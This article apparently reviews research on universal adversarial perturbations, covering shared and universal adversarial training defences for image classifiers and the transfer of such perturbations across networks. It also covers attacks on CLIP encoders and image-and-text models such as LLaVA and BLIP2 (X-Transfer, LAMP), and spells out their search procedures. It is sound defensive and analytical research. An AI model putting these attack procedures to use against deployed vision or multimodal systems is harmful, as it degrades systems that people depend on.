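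## Training models against perturbations shared by groups of images

In adversarial training, a defender computes perturbations against the current network, as an attacker would, adds them to training images, and adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the correct labels. Defenders usually compute a separate perturbation for each image. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead trained a network on ten stored universal perturbations, but this lowered the fooling rate of a new universal perturbation only from 93.7% to 76.2%.

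In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) suggest that networks trained against a stored set of universal perturbations overfit to that set. Computing a new universal perturbation for every batch would avoid this but take far too long. Their alternative, shared adversarial training, computes one perturbation for each small group of images.

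### The procedure

For CIFAR-10, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 images and split it into groups of s images.
2. Give each group a random starting pattern within an ℓ∞ budget ε.
3. Add the pattern to every image in its group, average the gradients of the loss over the group, and move the pattern by ε/2 according to the signs of the average. Cut it back to the budget. Do this four times.
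4. Adjust the weights to lower β · (loss on the perturbed images) + (1 − β) · (loss on the same images without perturbations). The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much robustness counts against normal accuracy.
5. Discard the patterns and draw the next batch.

The group size s corresponds to K. With s = 1, the procedure is ordinary adversarial training, and with s = 128, the whole batch shares one pattern. A group's pattern only has to work on that group, so it may not work on other images.

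The search caps each image's loss, as in the universal attack of Shafahi and colleagues. Here, the cap takes effect once the probability of the correct label falls to 20%.

Training time hardly changes with group size, because the same 128 images pass through the network the same number of times regardless. An epoch (one pass through the training set) took 189 seconds with or without sharing, compared with 3,118 seconds with the 2017 method of storing perturbations.

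### Why a larger group weakens the attack

Suppose that two groups of eight merge into one group of 16. Any pattern for the merged group was already available to both smaller groups, and each of them might have had a more damaging one. Merging groups can therefore only lower the average loss that the best patterns cause. If Lₛ is that loss for groups of s images, then for the same network and budget

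L_normal ≤ L_universal ≤ L₆₄ ≤ L₈ ≤ L₁

Ordinary adversarial training lowers L₁, which also limits the damage from universal perturbations. But it trains the network against a much stronger attack than any universal one. In the earlier linear example with ρ = 0.1, a pattern shared by 64 images affects each one about a third as much as a single-image pattern would. Training on the weaker shared patterns changes the network less and should reduce accuracy on unperturbed images less.

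Perturbation-only accuracy falls as K grows, which suggests a further reason. If shared patterns exploit fewer features that predict the correct label, a network may have to give up fewer useful features to resist them. Neither Mummadi and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested this connection.

### What group size changes

Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness as the smallest ℓ∞ norm at which they could find a universal perturbation that made the network misclassify at least 75% of test images. A higher value means a more robust network, though a stronger attack could lower the measured value. Before the defence, their CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 classified 93.3% of unperturbed images correctly and had a robustness of 14.9 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

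They fine-tuned this network with groups of 1, 8 and 64, nine budgets and four values of β. These are the results for ε = 8 and β = 0.7:

| Group size | Normal accuracy (%) | Robustness to universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5 | 45.8 |
| 8 | 89.1 | 39.8 |
| 64 | 91.7 | 30.9 |

At the same budget, larger groups preserved more accuracy but gave less robustness. Sharing perturbations therefore helps only when the defender also trains with a larger budget, giving up some of that accuracy for robustness. For β = 0.5, one run at each group size had a robustness of 38.1. Normal accuracy in these runs was 89.7% with single images at ε = 4, 89.0% with groups of eight at ε = 10, and 91.6% with groups of 64 at ε = 10. Groups of eight thus had no clear benefit over single images, while groups of 64 were about two points more accurate. According to the paper, groups larger than 64 brought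 little further gain in preliminary experiments.

In the main result, training against shared perturbations raised robustness to 44.1, about three times the original, at 89.9% accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training reached 42.1 at 89.1%, so most of the gain does not depend on sharing. Mummadi and colleagues call the ordinary method surprisingly effective and say it typically falls about 5 units short in robustness at equal accuracy. The individual figures are also noisy. In one series with single images, robustness rose from 55.8 to 93.3, then fell to 63.8, as the training budget increased from 18 to 22 to 26.

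The pattern was similar on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, where a wide ResNet-50 started with 77.6% accuracy and a robustness of 8.4. Training with perturbations shared by groups of 32 images raised robustness to 14.9 with almost no loss of accuracy, or to 25.6 with accuracy falling to 72.7%. In two other runs with the same robustness of 28.9, accuracy was 70.0% with groups of 32 and 66.7% with single images.

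Sharing helped more on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which a network has to label every pixel. Mummadi and colleagues trained one network with single-image perturbations at ε = 8 and another with perturbations shared by groups of five images at ε = 30. With these settings, the two networks performed about equally well on normal images. To succeed, a targeted attack had to make the network output the labels of a different, chosen street scene, with 95% agreement on average. The table gives the smallest norms at which attacks succeeded.

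| Training | Universal, targeted | Universal, untargeted | Single-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.9 | 8.5 | about 3 |
| Single images | 62.5 | 25.0 | 11.0 |
| Groups of five | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

Training on perturbations shared by groups of only five images nearly doubled robustness to universal perturbations, whereas groups of eight had made little difference on CIFAR-10. This is possibly because even a perturbation for a single image has to change about half a million pixel labels here, so making it work on four more images makes an already hard task much harder. However, the test used only 16 images.

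### Perturbations that people can see

A universal perturbation that still fools a hardened network has to be large enough to see. On Cityscapes, the targeted pattern for the network trained with groups of five showed the target street scene and dominated the original image. On CIFAR-10, the patterns for the most strongly hardened networks hid a cat so completely that a person could not have recognised it either, so a wrong label under a perturbation that large is not evidence of a weakness in the network.

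Perturbations can resemble their target even when the network has not been defended. Park and colleagues saw dogs, birds and cars in magnified perturbations for ordinary networks. Hardening a network raises the norm these patterns need to work, and on ImageNet it also made them smoother when the training budget was large.

Shafahi and colleagues describe the opposite change in a hardened AlexNet, whose universal perturbations had little geometric structure compared with those for the normal network. The two descriptions are compatible, because a perturbation that can't move images into another class is less likely to look like that class. Shafahi and colleagues kept the budget at 10, where the attack mostly failed, while Mummadi and colleagues increased the norm until the attack succeeded.

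Hardening also made the errors more varied. The undefended ImageNet network assigned nearly all images with an untargeted universal perturbation to one label, but the hardened networks spread them over many more classes.

### One perturbation that changes with the network

Shafahi and colleagues' universal adversarial training avoids the repeated search by keeping one perturbation δ throughout training. After each weight update on a perturbed batch, it moves δ by one signed step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss, then brings δ back within the allowed size.

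Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated so gradually could keep up with the changing weights. The large step reduces this problem. If δ starts at zero, each pixel change can only be −ε, 0 or ε, and two batches can move it from one extreme to the other. The pattern therefore depends mostly on recent batches, and its effective base set is probably closer to a few hundred images than to the whole training set.

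Computing the extra gradient for δ doubles the time normal training takes. A variant computes the gradients for δ and for the weights in the same pass, which adds almost no time. Benz and colleagues say that shared adversarial training takes 20 times as long as normal training. That seems too high for the procedure above, where four search steps and a weight update should take roughly five times as long.

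Benz and colleagues also reimplemented universal adversarial training, because its code was not public, and tested it with a different universal attack. The table compares accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 in the two studies, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. Shafahi's columns are for a wide ResNet, and Benz's are for a ResNet-18.

| Training | Shafahi, normal images | Shafahi, under attack | Benz, normal images | Benz, under attack |
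|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2 | 9.2 | 94.9 | 20.9 |
| Single-image perturbations | 87.3 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.6 |
| One universal perturbation | 93.5 | 91.8 | 93.7 | 88.5 |
| One perturbation per class | not tested | not tested | 93.6 | 93.0 |

Networks trained on single-image perturbations lost only about one percentage point of accuracy under a universal attack, but they had already lost accuracy on normal images. Universal adversarial training does better mainly because it avoids most of that earlier loss. A variant that needs less compute matched its 93.5% accuracy on normal images but reached only 86.1% under attack.

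Benz and colleagues introduced training with one perturbation per class because a network trained on a single universal perturbation remained weaker on birds, cats, deer and dogs. The 4.5-point gain could come from grouping images by class or from training on ten different patterns at once. Training with one perturbation for each of ten random groups of images would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper has no such control.

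On ImageNet, universal adversarial training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its accuracy on normal images from 56.4% to 49.5%. A variant that takes less compute reached only 28.3% under attack. Neither original paper tests the shared and universal methods against each other, and their results can't be compared directly because one reports a norm and the other reports accuracy at a fixed norm.

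### Little protection against single-image attacks

A network that resists all single-image perturbations within a budget also resists all universal ones, but the reverse does not hold. The wide ResNet that was 91.8% accurate under universal attack was 17.2% accurate under a strong single-image attack with the same budget. Under that single-image attack, accuracy was 45.8% after training on single-image perturbations and 0% after normal training.

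When Shafahi and colleagues updated δ with Adam, a standard optimiser, instead of the signed step, accuracy under universal attack was almost the same, at 91.6%, but accuracy under the single-image attack fell to 2.6%. Robustness to universal perturbations is therefore a very poor predictor of robustness to single-image ones.

On Cityscapes, too, the network trained with groups of five withstood larger universal perturbations than the one trained on single images, but single-image attacks succeeded against it at about half the norm they needed against the other network. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that this is because a single-image perturbation can erase parts of the picture, for example by weakening the edges of a windowsill, as well as add parts of the target scene. A universal perturbation isn't fitted to the edges in any one image, so it can't erase them and has to add stronger target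 patterns. As groups grow, their shared perturbations also become less able to erase, so training exposes the network to little erasure. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a visual comparison of two perturbations for one image.

### Later defences and tests

The defences ranked in the same order when Mummadi and colleagues attacked them with the 2016 algorithm instead of gradient steps. That is not a demanding test, because Shafahi and colleagues found the 2016 algorithm much weaker than their own attack on ordinary ImageNet networks after the same number of passes through the base set. The gradient aggregation and maximin searches came years after the original tests and might lower the published robustness figures.

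A later defence has been tested against gradient aggregation. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, fine-tune an existing network on at most 5% of its training data. They noticed that universal perturbations lower the entropy of late layers, which means that a few features dominate those layers' outputs. They therefore compute a separate perturbation for each training image that lowers this entropy, and train the network to label the perturbed images correctly, without computing any universal perturbations.

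Repair reduced the average success rate of targeted attacks across seven convolutional networks from 79.4% to 2.8%, and lowered normal accuracy by about two points. Against gradient aggregation, the average fell from 79.0% to 2.9% on six of the networks. Sun and colleagues describe testing the same perturbations before and after the repair. Generating new perturbations against the repaired networks would be a harder test.

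They compared their method with TRADES, a well-known form of single-image adversarial training, and found the familiar trade-off between accuracy under attack and accuracy on normal images. Accuracy under attack was 81.6% with TRADES and 69.3% with their method, but TRADES lowered accuracy on normal images by 11 points. They did not test shared or universal adversarial training, so it is unknown whether their method improves on those. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes another method that trains on patterns for each class and reportedly beats earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with less computation.

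Most work on defending image-and-text models concerns CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and supplies the image encoder for many larger models. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes existing defences as adversarial fine-tuning of a pretrained CLIP. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that short fine-tuning on ImageNet badly hurts performance on normal images, and instead trains on adversarial images from the start. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also covers methods that adapt the model during use or need no training. It is unclear whether anyone has trained these models against perturbations shared by groups of images, though a smaller loss of performance on normal images would be especially useful for them.

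## Transfer to other models

An attacker who cannot inspect a network can compute a universal perturbation on a different one and hope that it transfers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2016 that their perturbations fooled other networks on 39% to 74% of images. Park and colleagues found in 2021 that universal perturbations transfer much less well than single-image ones. Despite their apparent disagreement, these findings can both be true because the studies measured different things.

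### Fooling rates across six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation for each of six networks and tested it on the other five. The table gives the fooling rates (%) on the ImageNet validation set, with source networks in rows and target networks in columns.

| Source | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
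| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 84.0 |

The perturbation from VGG-19 fooled every other network on more than 53% of images, and the researchers concluded that it would probably work on an unknown network too. The one from GoogLeNet fooled the other networks on only 39% to 46%. The table has no figure for random noise, but on CaffeNet, noise with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed 10% of the labels. An ℓ∞ budget of 10 allows a norm of up to about 3,900, so noise might change somewhat more labels here. Even so, most of GoogLeNet's 39% to 46% is probably due to the pattern rather than to noise of that size.

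Transfer was best between networks of similar design. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in depth. Despite its name, VGG-F is closer to CaffeNet, since both have eight layers. The four rates within these two pairs average 73%, compared with 49% for the other 26.

Similarity between networks can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric, while the transfer rate between two networks depends on which one the perturbation was computed on. The VGG-16 perturbation fooled VGG-F on 63.4% of images, but the VGG-F perturbation fooled VGG-16 on only 42.1%. The choice of source network matters a good deal, with average fooling rates on other networks ranging from 43% for GoogLeNet to 62% for VGG-16. The fooling rate on the source network is a poor predictor of transfer. The VGG-F perturbation fooled its own network on 93.7% of images and the others on 50% on average, whereas the VGG-16 perturbation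 had a lower rate on its own network and a higher average rate on the others.

### Comparison with single-image perturbations

Park and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on a ResNet-18, using their ten broad ImageNet classes and an ℓ2 budget of 6.0. They tested these perturbations on a VGG16 and on a second ResNet-18 trained from a different random start. They counted an attack as successful only if the new network assigned the image to the chosen class t. They left out images that already belonged to t, since these make up a tenth of the test set and would count as successes without any perturbation. They also left out perturbed images that the source network still classified correctly. Single-image perturbations transferred better to both networks for all ten classes.

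Excluding the images on which a perturbation fails against the source network favours universal perturbations, because they fail there more often. If a universal perturbation fails on an image there, it will probably fail on that image against other networks too. The gap would therefore probably be wider if transfer were measured over all images, as in the 2016 experiment.

The 2016 table doesn't include single-image perturbations, so a universal perturbation that fools another network on half of all images may still do worse than single-image perturbations with the same budget. The two studies also define success differently. In the 2016 study, which used 1,000 fine-grained classes, an image of one breed of terrier counted as fooled if its label changed to another breed, whereas Park and colleagues required a change to one chosen class, such as from "dog" to "truck".

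Park and colleagues take the lower transfer as evidence that universal perturbations rely less on non-robust features that different networks share. But their comparison does not control for the strength of the attack. A single-image perturbation can use the whole budget on one picture, so it usually pushes that picture well past the source network's decision boundary. It can then lose much of its effect on a new network and still succeed. A universal perturbation may only just succeed on the source network, so even a small loss of effect could make it fail on a new one. In Park and colleagues' own scaling test, scaling up a universal perturbation raised its success rate on a separately trained network, which shows that strength matters. A fairer test would shrink the single-image perturbations until both kinds made the source network equally confident in t, and then compare transfer.

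### Any wrong label or one chosen class

A perturbation can seem to transfer or not depending on whether we count any label change or only changes to the target class. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues, who had proposed that images behave like noise to universal perturbations, computed a perturbation targeting the class "sea lion" on each of five networks. They used COCO photographs as the base set and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. In each cell of the table, the first number is the fooling rate and the second is the targeted success rate, both in per cent.

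| Source | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.5 / 49.6 | 54.8 / 0.01 | 60.4 / 0.13 | 58.7 / 0.09 | 47.0 / 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 53.3 / 0.02 | 75.5 / 62.1 | 50.5 / 0.17 | 48.8 / 0.14 | 34.9 / 0.34 |
| VGG-16 | 53.7 / 0.03 | 41.3 / 0.02 | 93.6 / 82.9 | 83.0 / 13.7 | 36.7 / 0.01 |
| VGG-19 | 53.7 / 0.02 | 39.8 / 0.02 | 83.4 / 44.5 | 92.5 / 75.6 | 35.4 / 0.01 |
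| ResNet-152 | 54.5 / 0.03 | 42.4 / 0.07 | 55.1 / 1.63 | 55.1 / 1.05 | 80.5 / 70.2 |

Perturbations computed on VGG-16 have a fooling rate of 83.0% on VGG-19 but a targeted success rate of only 13.7%. On ResNet-152, the rates are 36.7% and 0.01%. Excluding transfer between the two VGG networks, fooling rates average 49%, the same as for dissimilar networks in the 2016 table, but targeted success never exceeds 1.7%. A rate of 0.01% is about five images in 50,000. The ImageNet validation set contains 50 photographs of sea lions, so if Zhang and colleagues included them, the "sea lion" pattern must have stopped ResNet-152 from recognising most of them.

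It is also odd that perturbations from four different networks all had fooling rates between 53.3% and 54.5% on AlexNet. If transfer depended on what each source network had in common with AlexNet, the rates would probably vary more. Zhang and colleagues define the rate as the share of misclassified images. If that share includes images that AlexNet gets wrong without any perturbation, which are over 40% of the total, the perturbations added little to the rate. If it excludes them, almost any strong pattern may disturb AlexNet to about the same degree.

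In earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues, targeted single-image attacks also transferred poorly between families of networks, so the problem isn't specific to universal perturbations. Park and colleagues were able to compare the two kinds of attack partly because "bird" among ten classes is a much easier target than "sea lion" among a thousand.

### What different networks have in common

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of single-image perturbations to non-robust features that separately trained networks share. This fits the results of Park and colleagues, since universal perturbations transfer less than single-image ones and a new classifier learns less from them. It also fits Nakkiran's specially designed perturbations, which did not transfer and from which a new classifier did not learn. But the agreement between transfer and learning is weaker support than it looks, because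 both depend on whether a separately trained network can use what the perturbation contains.

Another explanation is that untargeted perturbations may transfer because they disrupt networks in general, even without features that predict the class. The early layers of most image networks detect edges and simple textures, and a strong artificial texture could overwhelm these detectors in any network. This would change many labels but produce little agreement on the new label, which is roughly what the "sea lion" table shows. The success of data-free attacks also supports this explanation. For example, the pseudo-semantic attack of 2025 transferred well although it was designed only to make activations large.

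A 2021 study of ImageNet pre-training by a different group, also led by a Zhang, provides evidence against this explanation. They computed a universal perturbation on a network trained on ImageNet and tested it on networks that classify pets, flowers, cars, food and other subjects. For each subject, they had one network fine-tuned from the ImageNet network and another trained from scratch. The perturbation clearly lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but had a trivial effect on those trained from scratch.

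The fine-tuned networks and those trained from scratch should both have had edge detectors. The researchers found the two more alike in the early layers than overall, which they attribute to shared edges and simple textures. If shared detectors were enough for transfer, the networks trained from scratch should have been vulnerable too. The test isn't conclusive, because even in the early layers the fine-tuned networks were mostly more similar to the ImageNet network than to the ones trained from scratch. Small differences between edge detectors might be enough to stop a precisely tuned perturbation from working.

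The same experiment shows that a fine-tuned network can inherit weaknesses from the pre-trained one. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the pre-trained weights and may leave many of their vulnerabilities in place. In another test, with pictures of letters, a perturbation computed on the finished fine-tuned network already worked at the start of fine-tuning, before the network had learned much from the letters. This inheritance explains why an attack on a public network can also threaten private networks built on it. It explains less of the transfer in the 2016 table, because those networks were mostly trained separately.

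Perturbations clearly transfer better between similar architectures, as the VGG pair shows in both tables. This does not explain why universal perturbations transfer less than single-image ones, because Park and colleagues found this gap even between two networks with the same architecture. The effect of architecture is also compatible with the shared-features explanation, since a network's design influences which features it learns.

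Comparing how networks respond to a pattern can help distinguish shared features from general disruption. Zhang and colleagues ran each "sea lion" pattern through pairs of networks and correlated the logits across all 1,000 classes. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.55 between VGG-16 and VGG-19, and from −0.11 to 0.36 for all other pairs. A very high "sea lion" logit on both VGG networks may account for part of their correlation. The weaker correlations elsewhere suggest that networks respond to a pattern in partly similar ways, but seldom similarly enough to assign it the same class. It would help to know which labels the fooled images received on the other networks. If AlexNet and GoogLeNet often assigned the same wrong label, they would share more than the targeted success rates suggest.

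### What the base set contributes

Extending the earlier linear illustration to several networks shows how a larger base set could help transfer even though single-image perturbations transfer better. For image i on network j, let gᵢⱼ be the vector of length 1 that points the way the attacker wants to go. Suppose that it has four parts at right angles to one another, with these shares of its squared length:

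- 0.1 is the same for every image and every network
- 0.3 depends on the image but is the same on every network
- 0.1 depends on the network but is the same for every image
- 0.5 is peculiar to this image on this network

The shares are invented. Averaging over K images on one network gives a vector of squared length 0.2 + 0.8/K, and δ points along it. For each kind of test, the effect per unit of budget is again the cosine of the angle between δ and the image's own vector. For example, the effect on an unseen image and a new network is 0.1/√(0.2 + 0.8/K).

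| K | Source network, base image | Source network, unseen image | New network, base image | New network, unseen image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 256 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

On a new network, a single-image perturbation has an effect of 0.40 when applied to its own image, while a universal one with K = 256 has an effect of only 0.22. Park and colleagues found this pattern. On unseen images, however, increasing the number of base images from one to 256 more than doubles the effect on a new network.

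The universal perturbation keeps about half of its effect on the new network (0.22 of 0.45), while the single-image perturbation keeps 40%. In this example, the universal perturbation transfers less in absolute terms, even though a larger proportion of it is shared between networks. Lower transfer alone therefore does not show that a perturbation contains proportionally fewer shared features.

Using more base images cannot remove the part of the perturbation that depends on the source network, because every image contributes the same amount of it. With a single source network, the perturbation's effect on a new network therefore can't exceed 0.22 on unseen images. With 16 source networks and 256 base images, the effect reaches 0.30.

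The earlier comparison of base sets of 500 and 10,000 images gives the most direct evidence on how the number of images affects transfer. The larger set raised fooling rates on the source networks and on others, with both the plain gradient method and the maximin search. As a share of the source rate, the rate on other networks rose from 53% to 61% for the plain method and from 64% to 67% for the maximin search. More images seem to help transfer mostly by making the perturbation more effective on all networks, though the plain method may also have gained from a longer search.

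Less is known about how the variety of the base images affects transfer. Park and colleagues give no figures for their remark about altered copies of one photograph, and the remark may not concern other models. Zhang and colleagues compared their four image collections only on the source networks, and their transfer table uses only COCO.

Park and colleagues measured transfer only for single-image perturbations and fully universal ones. Repeating the measurement for groups of K = 2, 4, 8 and more images, with the same number of search steps each time, would show where the drop occurs. The researchers would need to test each perturbation on both its own base images and unseen ones, because the illustration predicts that as K grows, transfer falls on base images and rises on unseen ones.

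### More source models for CLIP

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) varied the number of source models and kept the images the same. They attacked the image encoders of CLIP models, which can classify a picture without further training by choosing the class name that best matches it.

The attack makes the encoder's output for the perturbed picture as different as possible from its output for the original. It draws on a collection of 16, 32 or 64 source encoders but uses only some of them at each step:

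1. Draw 1,024 ImageNet images and add the current δ.
2. Give each encoder i the score Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ). Rᵢ is a running average of how similar its outputs for perturbed and original pictures still are, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has chosen it, and n is the total number of choices.
3. Choose the k encoders with the highest scores. These are encoders that δ does not yet fool, or that the attack has rarely tried.
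4. Average their losses, move δ one signed step to lower the average, and cut it back to an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255.

Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine encoders outside the collection. They measured success as the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. Average success over eight image datasets was 48.4% with one source encoder, 69.2% with 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64.

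The gain from using 16 encoders instead of one must come mainly from their variety, not from extra computation. With a collection of 16, using a single encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 at every step, and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8. Each step then takes about as much computation as in an attack with one source encoder. The scoring rule adds little, since choosing encoders at random from the same 16 gave 66.9%.

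The smaller gains beyond 16 encoders are harder to interpret because the collection of 64 adds larger encoders as well as more of them. It also contains near-duplicates, such as the same encoder saved after each of two successive passes through its training data.

Their results for C-PGC, an earlier attack on CLIP, also show the effect of changing the images while keeping the same source encoder. With a vision transformer as the source, average success was 51.6% for photographs from Flickr and 50.0% for photographs from COCO. With a ResNet, it was 24.3% and 24.2%. The choice of photographs therefore made almost no difference, but success more than doubled when the source was a vision transformer instead of a ResNet. This gap between encoders is probably somewhat exaggerated, because seven of the nine test encoders are vision transformers, and Huang and colleagues found that perturbations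 from ResNets transfer poorly to those. The nine also include each source encoder, so the averages do not measure transfer alone.

Huang and colleagues report that the choice of image collection did not affect transfer in their attack either, and conclude that the source encoders are the main factor. These comparisons vary which photographs the attacker uses, but do not show what would happen to transfer with only 100 of them.

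The visible patterns somewhat support the idea that transfer depends on features learned from data. Encoders trained on satellite images produced perturbations that looked like satellite images. More ordinary encoders produced shapes that people see as buildings, though CLIP encoders associated them with unrelated things such as cheese.

### Image-and-text models

Many models that answer questions about pictures use a CLIP encoder, so a perturbation could transfer to them because they share weights with a source encoder. Huang and colleagues made this less likely by excluding the encoders of the attacked models from their source collection. When BLIP2 wrote captions for COCO photographs, the relative drop in its score rose from 18.9% with one source encoder to 64.1% with 64. For LLaVA, the drop rose from 9.4% to 29.6%. More source encoders did not help against MiniGPT-4 on VizWiz, a set of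 questions about photographs, where the drop was 5.7% with one encoder and 4.0% with 64.

*LAMP* instead uses one source model and a more elaborate loss. It attacks models that process several pictures at once, and computes two universal perturbations for two of the pictures. The loss makes correct answers less likely and disturbs the language model's inner layers. It also increases attention from the unperturbed parts of the input to the perturbed pictures, so that the damage spreads. The search used 17,000 samples and the model Mantis-CLIP.

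The average success rate was 71.9% on Mantis-CLIP and between 71.9% and 79.9% on six other models. Transfer without any loss is surprising, and how success is measured probably explains part of it. *LAMP* counts every wrong answer as a success, and its definition does not exclude questions that a model would have got wrong without the perturbation. In NLVR2, one of its tests, the model must judge whether a statement about two photographs is true. The success rate there was 52.7% on Mantis-CLIP, about what guessing would produce.

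Two of the six other models belong to the same Mantis family as the source model, and the researchers attribute the transfer to the similar language models inside most open systems. Shared design or inherited weights could therefore explain some of the transfer. *LAMP* also scored higher than X-Transfer on all five tests with Mantis-CLIP, but *LAMP* computed its perturbations on that model, so the comparison does not show that they transfer better.

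The published tests of *LAMP* vary the budget and the number and position of the perturbed images, but not the number of samples or source models. Running the attack with 500 and 17,000 samples, first on one source model and then on several, would measure the two effects separately.
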